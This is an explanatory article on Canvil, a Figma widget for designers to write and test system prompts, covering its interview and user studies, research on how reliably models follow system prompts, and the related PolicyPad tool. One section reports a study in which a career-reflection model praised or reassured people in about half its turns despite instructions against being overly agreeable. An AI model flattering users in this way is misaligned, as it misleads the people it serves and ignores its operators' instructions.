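# Canvil and the designerly adaptation of large language models

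## The interviews with twelve designers and the idea of designerly adaptation

Canvil is a widget for Figma, a program design teams use to draw the screens of apps and websites together. A designer fills in a form on the widget, and the text becomes standing instructions for a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. K. J. Kevin Feng, Amy X. Zhang and David W. McDonald of the University of Washington built it with Q. Vera Liao and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research and Ziang Xiao of Johns Hopkins University. Feng and Xiao did the work while at Microsoft Research. The group posted a first account, *CANVIL* (2024), in January 2024 and published a reworked version, *Canvil* (2025), at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

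Canvil is a widget built to study a practice its creators call designerly adaptation. Roughly, designers change a model's behavior to suit their product, and the model's new behavior then changes what they want from the product. "Designer" here covers anyone with a hands-on role in the user experience (UX), which is everything a person encounters when using a product, including its screens, wording, order of steps, and responses. This includes content designers, who look after a product's language, and UX researchers, who study its users.

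### Prompts, training and materials

A prompt is text that someone gives a language model to get a response. A question typed into a chat window is a prompt for a single exchange. A product team writes a system prompt in advance, and it applies to every user's input in an application. "Always respond in a concise manner" would be a very short system prompt. Longer ones typically give the model a role and a task, and tell it how to handle requests it should refuse.

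Writing a system prompt is one form of adaptation, which means changing a general model's behavior for a particular use. Another is fine-tuning, in which engineers train the model further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning requires data, computing power and technical skill. Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged, so it is quick, takes few resources and is open to anyone who can write, but it is less dependable. Feng and colleagues compare prompting to a low-fidelity prototype, a rough version that a team can easily redo, and fine-tuning to a high-fidelity one, which behaves more like the finished product and is harder to change. They suggest trying ideas out with prompts first and fine-tuning once the team knows what it wants.

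Design researchers also describe AI as a design material, like wood or glass, that designers explore and shape and that has its own capabilities and limits. AI is awkward to work with because designers usually cannot see why a model produced a given output, the same input can give different outputs, and engineers describe models in terms that mean little to designers. Language models removed one obstacle by taking instructions in ordinary language, but it was still unclear whether designers inside companies got to write those instructions.

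### What the designers reported

In June and July 2023, Feng and colleagues held 30-minute online interviews with 12 designers at an unnamed large international technology company. All worked on products that used language models, including conversational search, question answering in specialist fields and text editing. Six were UX designers, four were content designers and two were UX researchers. Eight had at least six years of experience, and only two listed computing in their education. Feng labeled passages in the transcripts and merged the labels into broader themes over two further rounds, while co-authors wrote memos with supporting and contrasting interpretations.

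The researchers asked designers how much they knew about the models in their products, how far they took part in decisions about those models, and what they wanted from tools and processes. Adaptation kept coming up in the answers, though the researchers had not set out to study it.

The designers did not think a good product could run on an unadapted model. One recalled workplace software in which such a model brought up riddles: "tell me a riddle. I'm at work!" This is a user experience problem that no change to the layout would fix. Another designer said that their product already used three variants of one model, each with slightly different parameters, and chose among them based on what the user typed. Two others, who worked on search and question-answering products, wanted to serve people without technical backgrounds. A model could help by matching its language to the reader and introducing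 harder terms gradually.

Yet the designers who noticed such things could rarely act on them. Many knew that engineers adapted the model, and some assumed it without knowing. One designer set character limits so that a model's summaries would fit the interface, but could not set or try out the length of the model's output. The designer asked the engineers what a summary looked like at 50, 100 and 150 characters, and they ran the tests and sent back the results. Another designer described a similar exchange that could take a couple of weeks and wanted it to happen "in real time."

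A large majority of the twelve designers concluded that designers should take an active part in adaptation. This is not very surprising, since they were speaking about their own role, and no engineer gave the other side. There may have been good reasons for the arrangement, such as safety reviews or the cost of access. The character-limit case is stronger evidence than the designers' general opinion because it describes a procedure.

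In 2023, developers could try out models in playgrounds, web pages where they typed prompts and adjusted a model's settings. One interviewee tried several tools inside and outside the company and found them too technical, with settings such as "temperature" (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words) that many designers do not understand. A content designer complained that nothing made it easy to change a system prompt slightly, run the same queries again and see whether the change mattered. General playgrounds also lacked the product's own adapted model, which designers could try only by going through the engineers or waiting for a test release.

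It is unclear how far these findings apply beyond one company. The designers worked on active language-model projects at a large firm, so they were better placed than most to get access to a model, yet they still had to wait for it. This is decent evidence that the problem existed in 2023, but it doesn't show how common the problem was. Large companies also tend to divide work strictly between roles, while at a start-up the same person may design the screen and write the prompt.

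### Cross's design codes and the definition

To turn these complaints into a concept, Feng and colleagues drew on a 1982 essay on design education by Nigel Cross, a British design researcher. Cross described "codes" that designers use to translate between abstract requirements and concrete objects, in both directions.

Sketching, for example, lets a designer turn an abstract requirement into a concrete object, then use that object to revise the requirement. Suppose a designer wants readers to take in a summary at a glance, and draws a card with room for 50 characters. The designer puts real text on the card and finds that 50 characters leave out the date, the one fact readers need. The designer then amends the requirement so that the summary must still be readable at a glance but always include the date.

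When a language model writes the summary, someone has to take the extra step of turning the requirement into model behavior before there is any real text to look at. The interviewees could not do this themselves. In designerly adaptation, designers translate between their requirements and their designs, in both directions, by adapting a model's behavior.

The published version sets out four goals for a tool that supports designerly adaptation. The tool should sit inside the environment where designers already work, because interviewees had tried outside tools and dropped them. All twelve used Figma daily, so Canvil is a Figma widget. The tool should also let design requirements, including findings from user research, shape how the model behaves. It should let designers quickly change the model, try it and change it again. Finally, it should leave room for collaboration, since some changes,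 such as connecting a model to outside knowledge, will likely need an engineer whatever the designer writes.

Feng and colleagues described designerly adaptation differently in the January 2024 version, giving it three characteristics: it should require little technical expertise in AI, draw on what designers know about users, and give tinkering a major role. The first of Canvil's five goals was to support adaptation through system prompts. The 2025 version no longer ties adaptation to system prompts and accepts any technique that gives control over a model and that people without specialist training can use. Feng and colleagues mention feature clamping as one candidate, in which someone fixes the strength of an internal feature of the model that corresponds to a recognizable concept.

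Both versions draw on the same twelve interviews, so the change is in interpretation. It makes the concept more durable, because a definition based on system prompts would become dated as they did. But the concept now relies mainly on two-way translation to distinguish the practice from others, and the interviews support one direction better than the other. In the 2024 account, the designers talk mostly about getting their requirements into the model. They less often describe the model's behavior leading to a requirement. In one clear example, a UX researcher tried out a model and found that it did not recognize some of the acronyms its users might come across, so the researcher and the team suggested putting a glossary in the system prompt.

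### Is this prompt engineering?

Prompt engineering means rewording instructions until a model gives the desired output. Feng and colleagues argue that designerly adaptation differs because its end product is an experience and the prompt is only a means to it.

Designerly adaptation is hard to distinguish from engineers' prompt writing by watching a designer work. The designer writes instructions, tries a few inputs, and rewrites the instructions if the outputs aren't good enough. Canvil's form takes its fields from published guidelines for writing system prompts. Engineers, like designers, write system prompts to make a product that works.

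A study from the same summer blurs the line further. From June to August 2023, Subramonyam, Dieber and colleagues (2024), in *Content-Centric Prototyping of Generative AI Applications*, ran 13 online sessions with 39 practitioners from the United States and India. In each session, a UX practitioner, a software engineer and a product manager used MakerSuite, a prompt-prototyping tool, to prototype a tool that writes marketing text. Subramonyam and colleagues describe this work as prompt engineering, but the model's behavior also led the teams, which had never heard of designerly adaptation, to change the interface. When they saw how long the outputs ran, they wrote character counts into the prompt or took options away from the user. In one session, the product manager asked whether users should supply a fixed set of inputs or write freely and let the system ask for whatever was missing.

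The distinction between prompt engineering and designerly adaptation therefore depends on what a person is free to change when the output disappoints. Someone who can edit only the prompt, while the screens and requirements stay fixed, is doing prompt engineering, even if they are a designer. An engineer who removes a menu because the model works without it is doing designerly adaptation. On this reading, the concept describes a way of organizing work more than a skill specific to designers. Designerly adaptation still involves the usual difficulties of prompting, and Feng and colleagues say that system prompts can be hard to write and that nobody has established a standard way of writing them.

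### Designers' access to models since 2023

Even in 2023, access to a prototyping tool was not enough to put designers in charge. Everyone in the sessions that Subramonyam and colleagues ran had the tool open in a browser, but in most sessions the product manager led the opening discussion while the designer and the engineer mainly listened. None of the participants had built a generative AI application before, and one designer said, "I don't even know where to begin, to be honest."

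At some companies designers now write the system prompts. Microsoft's *Content Designers*, an undated article on the company's design site, reports that content designers write the prompts behind its assistant Copilot in a mix of Python and English. The staff it quotes found that conditional instructions (if the user does this, do that) worked well. They also found that some models tended to follow the end of their instructions and ignore the beginning, so a writer should repeat a hard rule at the end. The company's public design guidance, Microsoft's *Content engineering*, gives designers a four-part template covering role, task, rules and example output. It calls the system prompt a "shared design artifact" that designers refine with product managers, engineers and applied scientists. Atlassian's *When Words Meet Machines* presents content designers as leading a similar shift there, with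 the company's AI agent Rovo as the example.

These are companies praising their own staff, and they give no figures for how many designers do this work or how much of a designer's draft reaches the product. They also concern content designers, and a visual designer at the same firm might still be waiting on an engineer. One of the four content designers in the 2023 interviews had expected content designers to take on this work, because designers had been responsible for the voice and tone of products for years. The Microsoft pages can't show how the twelve interviewees' work changed, since Feng and colleagues don't name the interviewees' company.

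Much of the other research on designers and prompts is about using language models to do design work, such as asking ChatGPT for a page layout, rather than deciding how a product's model will behave toward its users. Ahmed and Imran (2025), in *The role of large language models in UI/UX design*, reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2025 and found prompt engineering among the common practices, but they selected studies in which language models help with design work, from first ideas to evaluation.

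Vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI writes it, comes closer. Li, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, interviewed 22 members of product teams who make working prototypes this way, and found gains in speed but also new imbalances of trust and responsibility within the teams. In principle, the designer with the character limits could now build a test page alone and look at all three lengths the same day, though someone else might still control the prompt in the live product.

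Feng and Zhang have also applied the idea outside product design. Feng, Cheong and colleagues (2025) built *PolicyPad*, a shared editor where group members draft policy statements for a model together, try out the resulting behavior in a private sidebar and share their findings with the group. They borrowed methods from UX prototyping, including storyboards and rapid iteration.

Where designers do have access, the trouble seems to have moved to a later step. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), including Liao and Xiao, interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 about how they evaluate products built on language models. Four were designers according to the text, or three according to the table of participants. One designer, who worked on a creative-writing assistant at a firm of fewer than five people, ran the same kind of prompt for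 different characters in a "gigantic spreadsheet" and scored the results out of ten to see which prompt did best. She had put together by hand something close to the comparison that the content designer in 2023 could find no tool for.

But 17 of the 19 struggled to turn such results into improvements. Another designer, on a product for municipal services, said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to act on if you do not know what caused it. The cause may be the wording of the prompt, the choice of model, its temperature, or the way the system retrieves documents. A designer who can edit only the system prompt can fix only the first of these.

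## How the Canvil widget works

Designers can use Canvil to edit a system prompt, choose a model and set the temperature, and see the result beside the screens it affects. They can't use it to change how a product retrieves documents. Feng and colleagues built the widget as a technology probe, a working prototype that researchers give people to study a practice and prompt ideas. Researchers don't need to show that a probe outperforms rival tools. The name joins "canvas" and "anvil."

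### The form

A new Canvil is a blank card that the designer can place anywhere on the Figma canvas. Most of the card is the Main Form, which has five text fields. The model profile describes the model's role, character and tone. The audience setting describes the people who will use it. The core instructions give the steps the model should follow and, where it matters, the format of its input and output. The guardrails cover sensitive or off-topic requests, and the example inputs and outputs show the behavior the designer wants.

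Earlier tools, such as PromptInfuser, which connects prompts to interface mock-ups, offered one open text box. Feng and colleagues chose separate fields to encourage designers to think about the model from several sides, including who will use it and what they are trying to do. Small fields also make it easier to change one thing at a time. These reasons are sensible, but the group did not compare the form with a single text box, so nobody knows how much the structure helps.

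The fields come from technical documentation, including Anthropic's guide to system prompts, and from research on giving models personas. Canvil's form covers everything in Microsoft's four-part template and adds the audience, which designers and UX researchers tend to know most about. Feng and colleagues concede that the fields can overlap. For example, "Explain terms a beginner wouldn't know" could go in the model profile, the audience setting or the core instructions.

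### Trying a prompt and copying it

In the Playground Area below the form, the designer enters text a user might type and reads the model's response. Selecting the card opens a menu with options to change the card's color, generate a response and open the settings.

Designers can generate a response in two ways. Playground Mode, the default, takes the input from the Playground Area and puts the response there too. Design Mode works on the screens themselves, which Figma builds from layers, separate objects such as a button or a block of text. The designer picks one text layer for Canvil to read and another for it to write to. For example, Canvil can send the text in a mock search box to the model and put the response in the card below, at its real size. The designer in the 2023 interviews who was setting character limits for summaries could have used this mode to check whether a summary fitted.

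Feng and colleagues reduced the options in OpenAI's programming interface to four settings: the model, the temperature, the maximum length of a response, and stop words, which make the model stop writing when it produces them. They renamed temperature "creative randomness" because interviewees had found the original term confusing. The maximum length cuts a response off wherever the limit falls, so a designer who wants a short summary that ends properly has to ask for one in the form.

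Duplicating a Canvil copies its text and settings, so a designer can copy a finished card, change only the guardrails, and run the same input through both. This partly provides the comparison a content designer asked for in 2023, though designers still have to run each card and judge the responses by eye.

Canvil is a widget so that people can collaborate on it. Everyone working in a file sees the same widget and can edit it together, whereas a plugin, Figma's other kind of add-on, runs for one person at a time. Canvil also runs in FigJam, Figma's whiteboard program, but without Design Mode, because widgets there cannot read or edit design layers. A button copies the whole prompt so that colleagues who work outside Figma, such as data scientists, can paste it into their own code.

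### From the form to the model

When the designer selects "Generate," Canvil puts the text of each field under a fixed heading in markdown, a plain-text notation for headings and lists. It adds a closing instruction and marks where the system prompt begins and ends. It then sends the prompt, the user's text and the settings to an OpenAI model.

Take a meal planner for people who keep halal, meaning that they follow Islamic dietary rules. A designer might fill in the form like this:

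| Field in the form | Heading in the prompt | Text under the heading |
|---|---|---|
| Model profile | Context | You are a friendly cooking assistant in a meal-planning app. |
| Audience setting | Users | Home cooks who keep halal and have about 40 minutes on a weeknight. |
| Core instructions | Core Instructions | The user lists ingredients. Suggest one dinner that uses them. Give its name and no more than five steps, in 80 words or fewer. |
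| Guardrails | Guardrails and Limitations | Never suggest pork or alcohol. If the user lists either, leave it out, mention this and offer a substitute. Decline requests that are not about food. |
| Example inputs/outputs | Example User Inputs and Responses | Input: chickpeas, spinach, rice. Response: Spiced chickpeas with spinach, followed by four short steps. |
| None (fixed text) | Final Instructions | Canvil's own wording, which tells the model to follow all its instructions closely. |

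The designer types "chicken thighs, mushrooms, cream, white wine" into the Playground Area as a test. Canvil sends the model everything in the table as the system prompt and the four ingredients separately as the user's input.

The first version of Canvil offered GPT-3.5-Turbo, a variant that accepts longer inputs (GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k), and GPT-4. Feng and colleagues say that adding other models, including a team's own, would take only light engineering. Until someone does that work, the designer tests a general OpenAI model rather than the one in the product, as was also the case with the playgrounds of 2023.

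### What a test can reveal

Suppose the model suggests chicken in a creamy mushroom sauce, mentions that it has left out the wine, and offers white wine vinegar as a substitute. The response follows the prompt, but Muslims disagree about whether vinegar made from wine is permissible, and the designer had not considered this. The designer now has a question to ask users and may need to add a line to the guardrails. Here the model's behavior has led to a design requirement. The 2023 interviews gave less evidence of translation in this direction. If the designer runs the test in Design Mode, they may also find that 80 words don't fit on the card.

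A single test is enough to show that something is possible, but it is a poor way to find out how often it happens because responses vary from run to run. Designers who later used Canvil noticed this variation.

This makes it risky to compare two versions by running each once. Suppose the designer copies the card, adds "including wine vinegar" to the guardrails, and gets a response without vinegar. The edit may have worked, or the response may have left out vinegar by chance. If the original prompt produced vinegar in half of its responses (an invented figure) and the edit made no difference, one run of each version would still show vinegar before the edit and none after it a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5).

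Rare failures are even easier to miss. Suppose an instruction fails in 2% of responses (another invented figure). If each run is independent, the chance that it passes ten tests in a row is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The designer would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A product that gives 10,000 responses a day would produce about 200 failures. If those are responses of 85 words, few people will care, but 200 recipes containing wine would be a serious fault in a halal meal planner.

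Turning down the creative randomness makes repeated responses more alike, but it doesn't show whether the instruction holds for other ingredients.

### How reliably models follow system prompts

Current models are good at following one clear instruction when nothing contradicts it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on rules about things like format, language and tone. When only the system prompt contained the rule, every model followed it more than 94% of the time.

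Adding more rules makes full compliance much less likely. For *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules at once, such as a word count and lists of words to use or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 93.8% of its essays when there were 10 rules, 75% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. No other model exceeded 2% with 80. This measure is strict, because breaking a single rule fails the whole essay. If rules failed independently, a model that followed each one about 96% of the time would roughly match Sonnet 5's result at 40 rules. Still, a designer usually wants all the rules to hold. The short halal prompt already contains about ten, and a real product could easily need more.

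The markdown headings that Canvil adds probably have little effect on the model. Eliav found no reliable advantage for markdown over plain text in any of the five models, and one model did slightly better with plain text.

How well a model follows its prompt also seems to depend on the kind of rule. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) examined whether a GPT-4o system that helped people reflect on their careers followed its system prompt. In the larger of two studies, with transcripts from 122 people, 72% of responses kept to the prompt's two-sentence limit. The prompt also warned against being overly agreeable, yet the model praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its turns, or roughly a third if brief openers such as "Great" are excluded. The prompt asked for gently challenging questions, but the model challenged people in 1.2% of its turns. The rate was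 about the same in the smaller study, where the prompt did not mention challenge.

GPT-4o is an old model, and the two studies had different participants and prompts. The result still raises a concern for Canvil because designers use its model profile to specify character and tone. A designer can count the words in a response, but it takes many conversations to notice that a model almost never challenges anyone. An instruction such as "if the plan has no deadline, ask for one" might be easier to check.

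Users can also ask for something the system prompt rules out, such as a 300-word recipe when the prompt allows 80 words. *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark, found that models performed worse as more of the input conflicted with the system message. In a later study, Balp-Straffon and colleagues put one rule in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message. The share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%, depending on the model. A test result in Canvil therefore applies only to the model tested, and the designer should repeat the test if the team changes models.

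The system prompt may even contradict itself. In the halal example, the core instructions call for a dinner that uses the listed ingredients, but the guardrails, in the next field, exclude some of them. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, studied such conflicts in 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When two conflicting instructions were both in the system message (or its equivalent), the models followed the later one in only 11% to 36% of the responses that followed either. Canvil's template puts the guardrails after the core instructions, so these models would tend to follow the core instructions when the two conflict.

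Microsoft's content designers reported the reverse, that some models followed the end of their instructions and ignored the beginning. The two accounts concern different models, and neither is enough to predict which instruction the model in a particular product will follow. It is safer to remove the conflict, in this case by writing "uses the permitted ingredients" in the core instructions. The designer may have to reread the form to find the conflict, because responses seldom contain a warning about it. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that flagged or hedged a conflict between two instructions and found them in at most 2.92% of the responses that followed one of the two.

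Reliability also depends on how people phrase a request. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on close variants of the prompts in a standard test, with new wording or a slightly different word limit. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original test. When it had to pass all ten versions of a prompt to get credit, its score fell by 18.3%, to about 78%. The rules were in the user's prompt, so this is indirect evidence about system prompts, but it is still a good reason to try "chicken, mushrooms and a splash of wine" as well as the tidy list.

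Each test in Canvil consists of one input and one response, which makes long conversations harder to check. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, cites studies in which instructions became unstable over many turns. A cook who exchanges several messages with the meal planner about substitutes could reach a point in the conversation that no single test would cover.

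## What seventeen designers did with Canvil

In the 2023 interviews, designers talked mostly about getting their requirements into a model. Few could try one out and change their minds based on what it did. Feng and colleagues wanted to see what designers would do with access to a model, so they gave Canvil to 17 designers in six groups and asked them to design part of a fictional product.

### The sessions

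Each session lasted 90 minutes and took place over a video call and in Figma. The first 20 minutes covered introductions and a demonstration of Canvil. The designers then worked alone for 40 minutes, each on a separate canvas. In the last 30 minutes, they filled in a usability questionnaire and discussed their work in a group interview.

The product was a food app called Feasto, with a planned feature that suggests three-course menus from a list of ingredients. The designers' task was to design the part of the screen where people see the menus and respond to them. The researchers supplied starter screens, sample inputs, blank Canvils and short descriptions of three groups of users. Each designer had to cover at least two of the groups. The suggested time for each group was ten minutes on the Canvil and ten on the screen.

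| Users | Diet | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Western United States | Many avoid much meat and eat fish instead; some have nut allergies | Tend to follow precise recipes |
| Turkey | Many keep halal, avoid pork and alcohol, and fast during Ramadan | Treat recipes as loose guidelines |
| India | Many are vegetarian; many avoid onion and garlic during certain festivals | Rarely use written recipes |

Eight of the designers worked at a large technology company and had already designed for language models. The other nine came from an online design community run by a public university in the United States and had not designed for language models before. Three of those nine were students, and none of the nine had more than five years of experience. Feng and colleagues number the participants P1 to P17, and the university group is P1 to P9.

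### Turning user descriptions into prompts

P12 wrote a guardrail for the Turkish users that ruled out pork and alcohol and told the model to suggest meals for before dawn and after dusk during Ramadan. P15 noticed that the groups needed different kinds of strictness. The model could change recipes for the Turkish users but never include forbidden ingredients. It should also consider the American users' diets, but a mistake there would not breach anyone's religious practice.

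P15's distinction is more useful than a general instruction to respect people's diets, since designers can use it to decide where to test most thoroughly. But it is incomplete, because some of the American users had nut allergies and a mistake could put them in the hospital.

Other designers changed the model's vocabulary and persona. P4 told the model to use Indian names for ingredients, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. P5 wrote two personas for the Indian users, a time-pressed head chef at a five-star restaurant in New Delhi and a mother helping her son cook quick meals in a hostel. P5 thought the models played both very well.

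So designers with no experience of language-model products could turn user research into instructions within minutes. But the researchers had already done much of the work, since the description P12 read mentioned pork, alcohol and Ramadan. On a real project, someone has to find out what users eat and decide which of their habits the product must accommodate.

### When the output disappointed

The designers revised their prompts after seeing the model's responses. P3 first got a hard-to-read paragraph, so P3 asked for a numbered list. P13's model used the same ingredients in every course, so P13 adjusted the prompt to get more variety. P11 found that telling the model what to do worked better than telling it what to avoid. By itself, this is ordinary prompt engineering, because the designers changed the wording of their prompts but not the screen.

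P8 wanted recipes with a certain level of detail, but the model fell short until P8 prompted it more forcefully. P8 then added a small text box to the interface where users could say how detailed they wanted the instructions to be.

In P4's case, the model's output influenced the design instead. P4 started with a particular group of users and a tone in mind, but after running the prompt several times, said, "My design direction changed when I saw the output." P4 liked one response best because it was short enough to scroll through comfortably, and tried it in a new layout, which worked well. P4 then made length a requirement along with tone.

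Two other cases concern the type of interface. P17 saw how much small changes in a prompt affected the model, and began to consider whether to use a chat window or a form with fixed fields. P14 got stuck on Canvil's field for example inputs and outputs, unsure whether the model should output a recipe or first ask about dietary restrictions and preferences. P14 would have had to settle this question about the product sooner or later.

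The cases of P4 and P8 are the best evidence for designerly adaptation in either study, because these designers changed a requirement or a screen in response to what a model did. Feng and colleagues use words like "many" and "often" instead of counting such behavior, so it is hard to tell whether P4 and P8 were typical.

Some designers also wanted to keep work on the model more separate from work on the interface. P1 found it hard to do both at once, especially if a long response meant rearranging the layout, and preferred to get the model right in the Playground first. P8 called it "a little scary" to have Canvil write directly into text boxes. Feng and colleagues had aimed for close integration with the design environment, and they conclude that designers need more control over it.

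### Trouble with the form

Many designers had no clear idea how each field affected the output or how much to write. Some wrote long, detailed instructions while others wrote very little, and some of them were pleasantly surprised by how well the model worked. P6 found it hard to predict the next response because each one seemed different from the last. P7 wanted to work on the model profile alone and asked for a way to shrink the other fields.

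This weakens the case for the form a little. Feng and colleagues expected separate fields to help designers think about a model from several sides, and P14's question suggests they can. But separate fields also make it easy to assume that each has its own effect, even though Canvil sends the model a single block of text.

A more serious limitation was Canvil's model. P14 said that "linking to the vanilla ChatGPT model isn't specific enough" and wanted to connect Canvil to the developers' own model to see the responses users actually got. P13, who worked on a product with separate versions for businesses and consumers, could imagine prototyping a different model for business customers. P10 had worked with teams that trained models for particular kinds of user, and thought Canvil would make this "much more practical than taking Python classes, which I've done."

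### Sharing the work

The designers saw one another's Canvils only after the design task, but some still picked up ideas from them. After seeing P6's Canvil, P4 started thinking about timers and Hindi slang. P1 learned from P2's Canvil that the model could produce several recipes at once. P1's group was intrigued that P1 had used one Canvil to write test inputs for another. P5 liked being able to comment on a colleague's Canvil, as on anything else in Figma. P10's team tracked its prompts in a spreadsheet, and P10 thought a shared canvas would be a big improvement.

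The designers also expected Canvil to help them work with other professions. P11 thought the copy button would make it easy to hand a prompt to a data scientist. P17 thought that even a prompt that did not work would give engineers something concrete to look at. P2, a design student, thought product managers would love to play with the widget.

The designers learned from each other's forms during the session, but they could only predict how the handover to engineers would go, because no engineer, data scientist or product manager took part. P11 and P17 could draw on experience with language-model projects when making their predictions, while P2 had no such experience.

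### Findings from the first version

The January 2024 account included three themes that Feng and colleagues left out of the published version. All three came from the same sessions, so their absence doesn't mean the themes were wrong.

Designers worried that adaptation could introduce bias. P11 wanted a model specific enough for people to relate to but that didn't leave anyone out, and thought a very general one would be dull. This problem arises easily. The study materials said that many users in Turkey keep halal, and P12 turned this into a rule for the whole group. Under that rule, a Turkish user who drinks wine would get the same restricted menus, and an observant Muslim in California might get no restrictions at all.

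A possible solution, from the second theme, is to let users do some of the adapting. P15 doubted that designers could cover every need around the world and suggested that past a certain point users should decide for themselves. P10 liked the idea but did not want users to start from nothing, and proposed five or six ready-made personalities to choose from. P11 suggested a setting that would adjust the model's behavior by region. That setting would still have the problem of the wine drinker in Turkey unless users could override it. Asking users directly about religious rules and allergies would be simpler.

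The third theme was how a design team might divide the work. Participants discussed two methods, though none of the groups tried either. P8 preferred what Feng and colleagues call "tinker and unite," in which everyone writes a complete prompt and the team then merges the best parts. This would need some ground rules, such as a common audience setting, or nobody could tell which change had made the difference. In "divide and conquer," each field goes to the person who knows most about it. P7, who specialized in visual design, had struggled to prioritize the content and would have liked a content designer's help. After hearing this, P8 agreed that a team could give the audience setting to whoever knew the users best.

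### The usability score

The questionnaire was the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke developed in 1986. It has ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use," and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Half the statements are positive and half are negative. The researcher converts each answer to a number from 0 to 4, where 4 is the most favorable, adds the ten numbers and multiplies the total by 2.5. The result runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage. Someone who chose the middle option every time would score 50.

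Canvil scored an average of 69.94 on the System Usability Scale, with a standard deviation of 12.18, which Feng and colleagues call "above average." *SUStisfied?*, an article from the user experience professional association UXPA, gives the average as 68, based on almost 500 studies with more than 5,000 users. A score of 70 beats about 56% of the products in that collection. *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps* (Hyzy, Bond and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard deviation of the usual benchmark as 12.5, so Canvil was less than a sixth of a standard deviation above the average product.

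With 17 people, even that small lead is uncertain. The standard error is 12.18/√17, or about 2.95. Multiplying this by 2.12, the value for a sample of this size, gives a margin of about 6.3 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 64 to 76, so Canvil could be somewhat below average or comfortably above it. This interval was calculated for this reference and does not come from the paper.

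Settling the matter would take a much larger study. Lewis and Sauro, in *Sample Sizes for Comparing SUS to a Benchmark*, calculate that demonstrating a two-point lead requires 486 people, for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the lead. Canvil's scores varied less than they assume, and adjusting for this by their method lowers the number to about 230. By the same method, 17 people are enough to detect a lead of about 7.5 points.

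The reported mean of 69.94 isn't possible with 17 complete questionnaires. Each person's score must be a multiple of 2.5, so the nearest possible means are 69.85 and 70.00. A skipped question or a rounding error might explain the difference, which is too small to matter.

Even a precise score would be little evidence about designerly adaptation, because the scale measures how easy people find a tool to use. UXPA cautions that it cannot identify what is wrong with a tool. In one comparison, people who had looked at a website for five seconds gave it much the same scores as people who had spent ten minutes on tasks. The score suggests that Canvil was not awkward enough to spoil the study, which is probably all Feng and colleagues needed from it.

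### How much the study can support

The study's biggest gap is the lack of a comparison tool. P4 might have discovered the value of a short response just as easily in ChatGPT, with Figma open in another window. P14 might or might not have raised the same question about examples if given a blank text box. Without a second condition, we can't separate the effect of Canvil from the effect of simply giving designers access to a model.

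No cooks in Turkey or California tried the Feasto screens, and no independent designers rated them. When the designers said that a change had worked, they were relying on their own impressions of a few responses, which are weak evidence of how reliably a system prompt works.

The task was also easy in some respects. The designers knew enough about food from everyday life to spot a bad menu without expert help. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that designers in less familiar fields, such as accessibility, may need to work closely with specialists. The designers also had only forty minutes to design two versions of a screen with an unfamiliar tool, so they couldn't find out whether a prompt would fail after a week of use. Feng and colleagues suggest following product teams through the whole development of a feature.

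The researchers recruited from two places to see whether experience with language models made a difference. They found little difference, except that the experienced designers drew more connections to how they had worked with models before. But all the experienced designers came from the company and all the others from the university community. The company group also included the only designers with six or more years in the profession. If experience helped the first group and something else, such as greater ease with new tools, helped the second, the two effects could cancel out. And with groups of eight and nine people, only a large difference would have stood out.

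Feng and colleagues anticipate the first of these objections. They argue that Canvil is a technology probe, and that researchers judge probes "by their ability to shed new light on the phenomena of study" rather than by comparing them with a baseline.

This is a good defense of some claims. One clear case, such as P4's, is enough to show that a designer can turn a model's output into a new requirement. The same goes for P8's text box and the confusion over the fields. None of these observations depends on a baseline. The defense doesn't cover claims that Canvil works better than a playground, that its form improves prompts, or that designerly adaptation leads to better products. It doesn't cover the usability score either, because "above average" is already a comparison.

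One purpose of a probe, in the tradition that Feng and colleagues cite, is to understand people in a real-world setting, but this study used a fictional app and a structured exercise. The researchers accept that the results depend on Canvil's particular features, and say they addressed this by presenting findings that were not tied to the form or the task. They only partly did so, because P14's question came straight from a field in the form, and the guardrails that P12 and P15 wrote came from the user descriptions.

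The January 2024 version proposed a four-step workflow in which a team studies its users, puts the findings into a system prompt, develops the prompt and the interface together, and shares the results with the wider team. The study gives decent support to the middle two steps. The researchers did the first step for the participants, and in the last step participants shared their results only with other designers.

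### PolicyPad and its baseline

Feng and colleagues did run a comparison for PolicyPad, the shared editor in which groups draft rules for a model, and published it at CHI in 2026. Feng and Zhang worked on both tools, but Liao did not work on PolicyPad. The PolicyPad paper cites Canvil only as related work and does not present PolicyPad as Canvil's successor.

PolicyPad grew out of 19 workshops that OpenAI held with nine mental health experts from January to April 2024. The experts drafted rules for how a model should respond to people in distress, but had no model that followed the rules, so they could not see how their wording affected a model's responses. The designer who had to ask engineers to test summary lengths was in much the same position.

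The evaluation involved 22 experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, in eight groups. Every group used both PolicyPad and a simpler version, writing rules about conversational tone with one and safety guardrails with the other, and had 25 minutes to draft with each. Feng and colleagues varied the order of the tools and which task went with which tool. Both versions had the same shared editor and model to test, but only PolicyPad had a checklist of what makes a good rule and built-in example conversations that a group could open and edit together.

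With PolicyPad, 51.9% of the rules were new compared with published ones such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, against 18.2% with the simpler version. There were 40 new rules with PolicyPad and 10 with the simpler version, which implies totals of about 77 and 55. Under one of the new rules, the model should answer "what can I do" questions and leave "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. Experts from other groups then rated how important the rules were and how much they agreed with them. The median was 4 out of 5 for both tools, with no significant difference on either measure.

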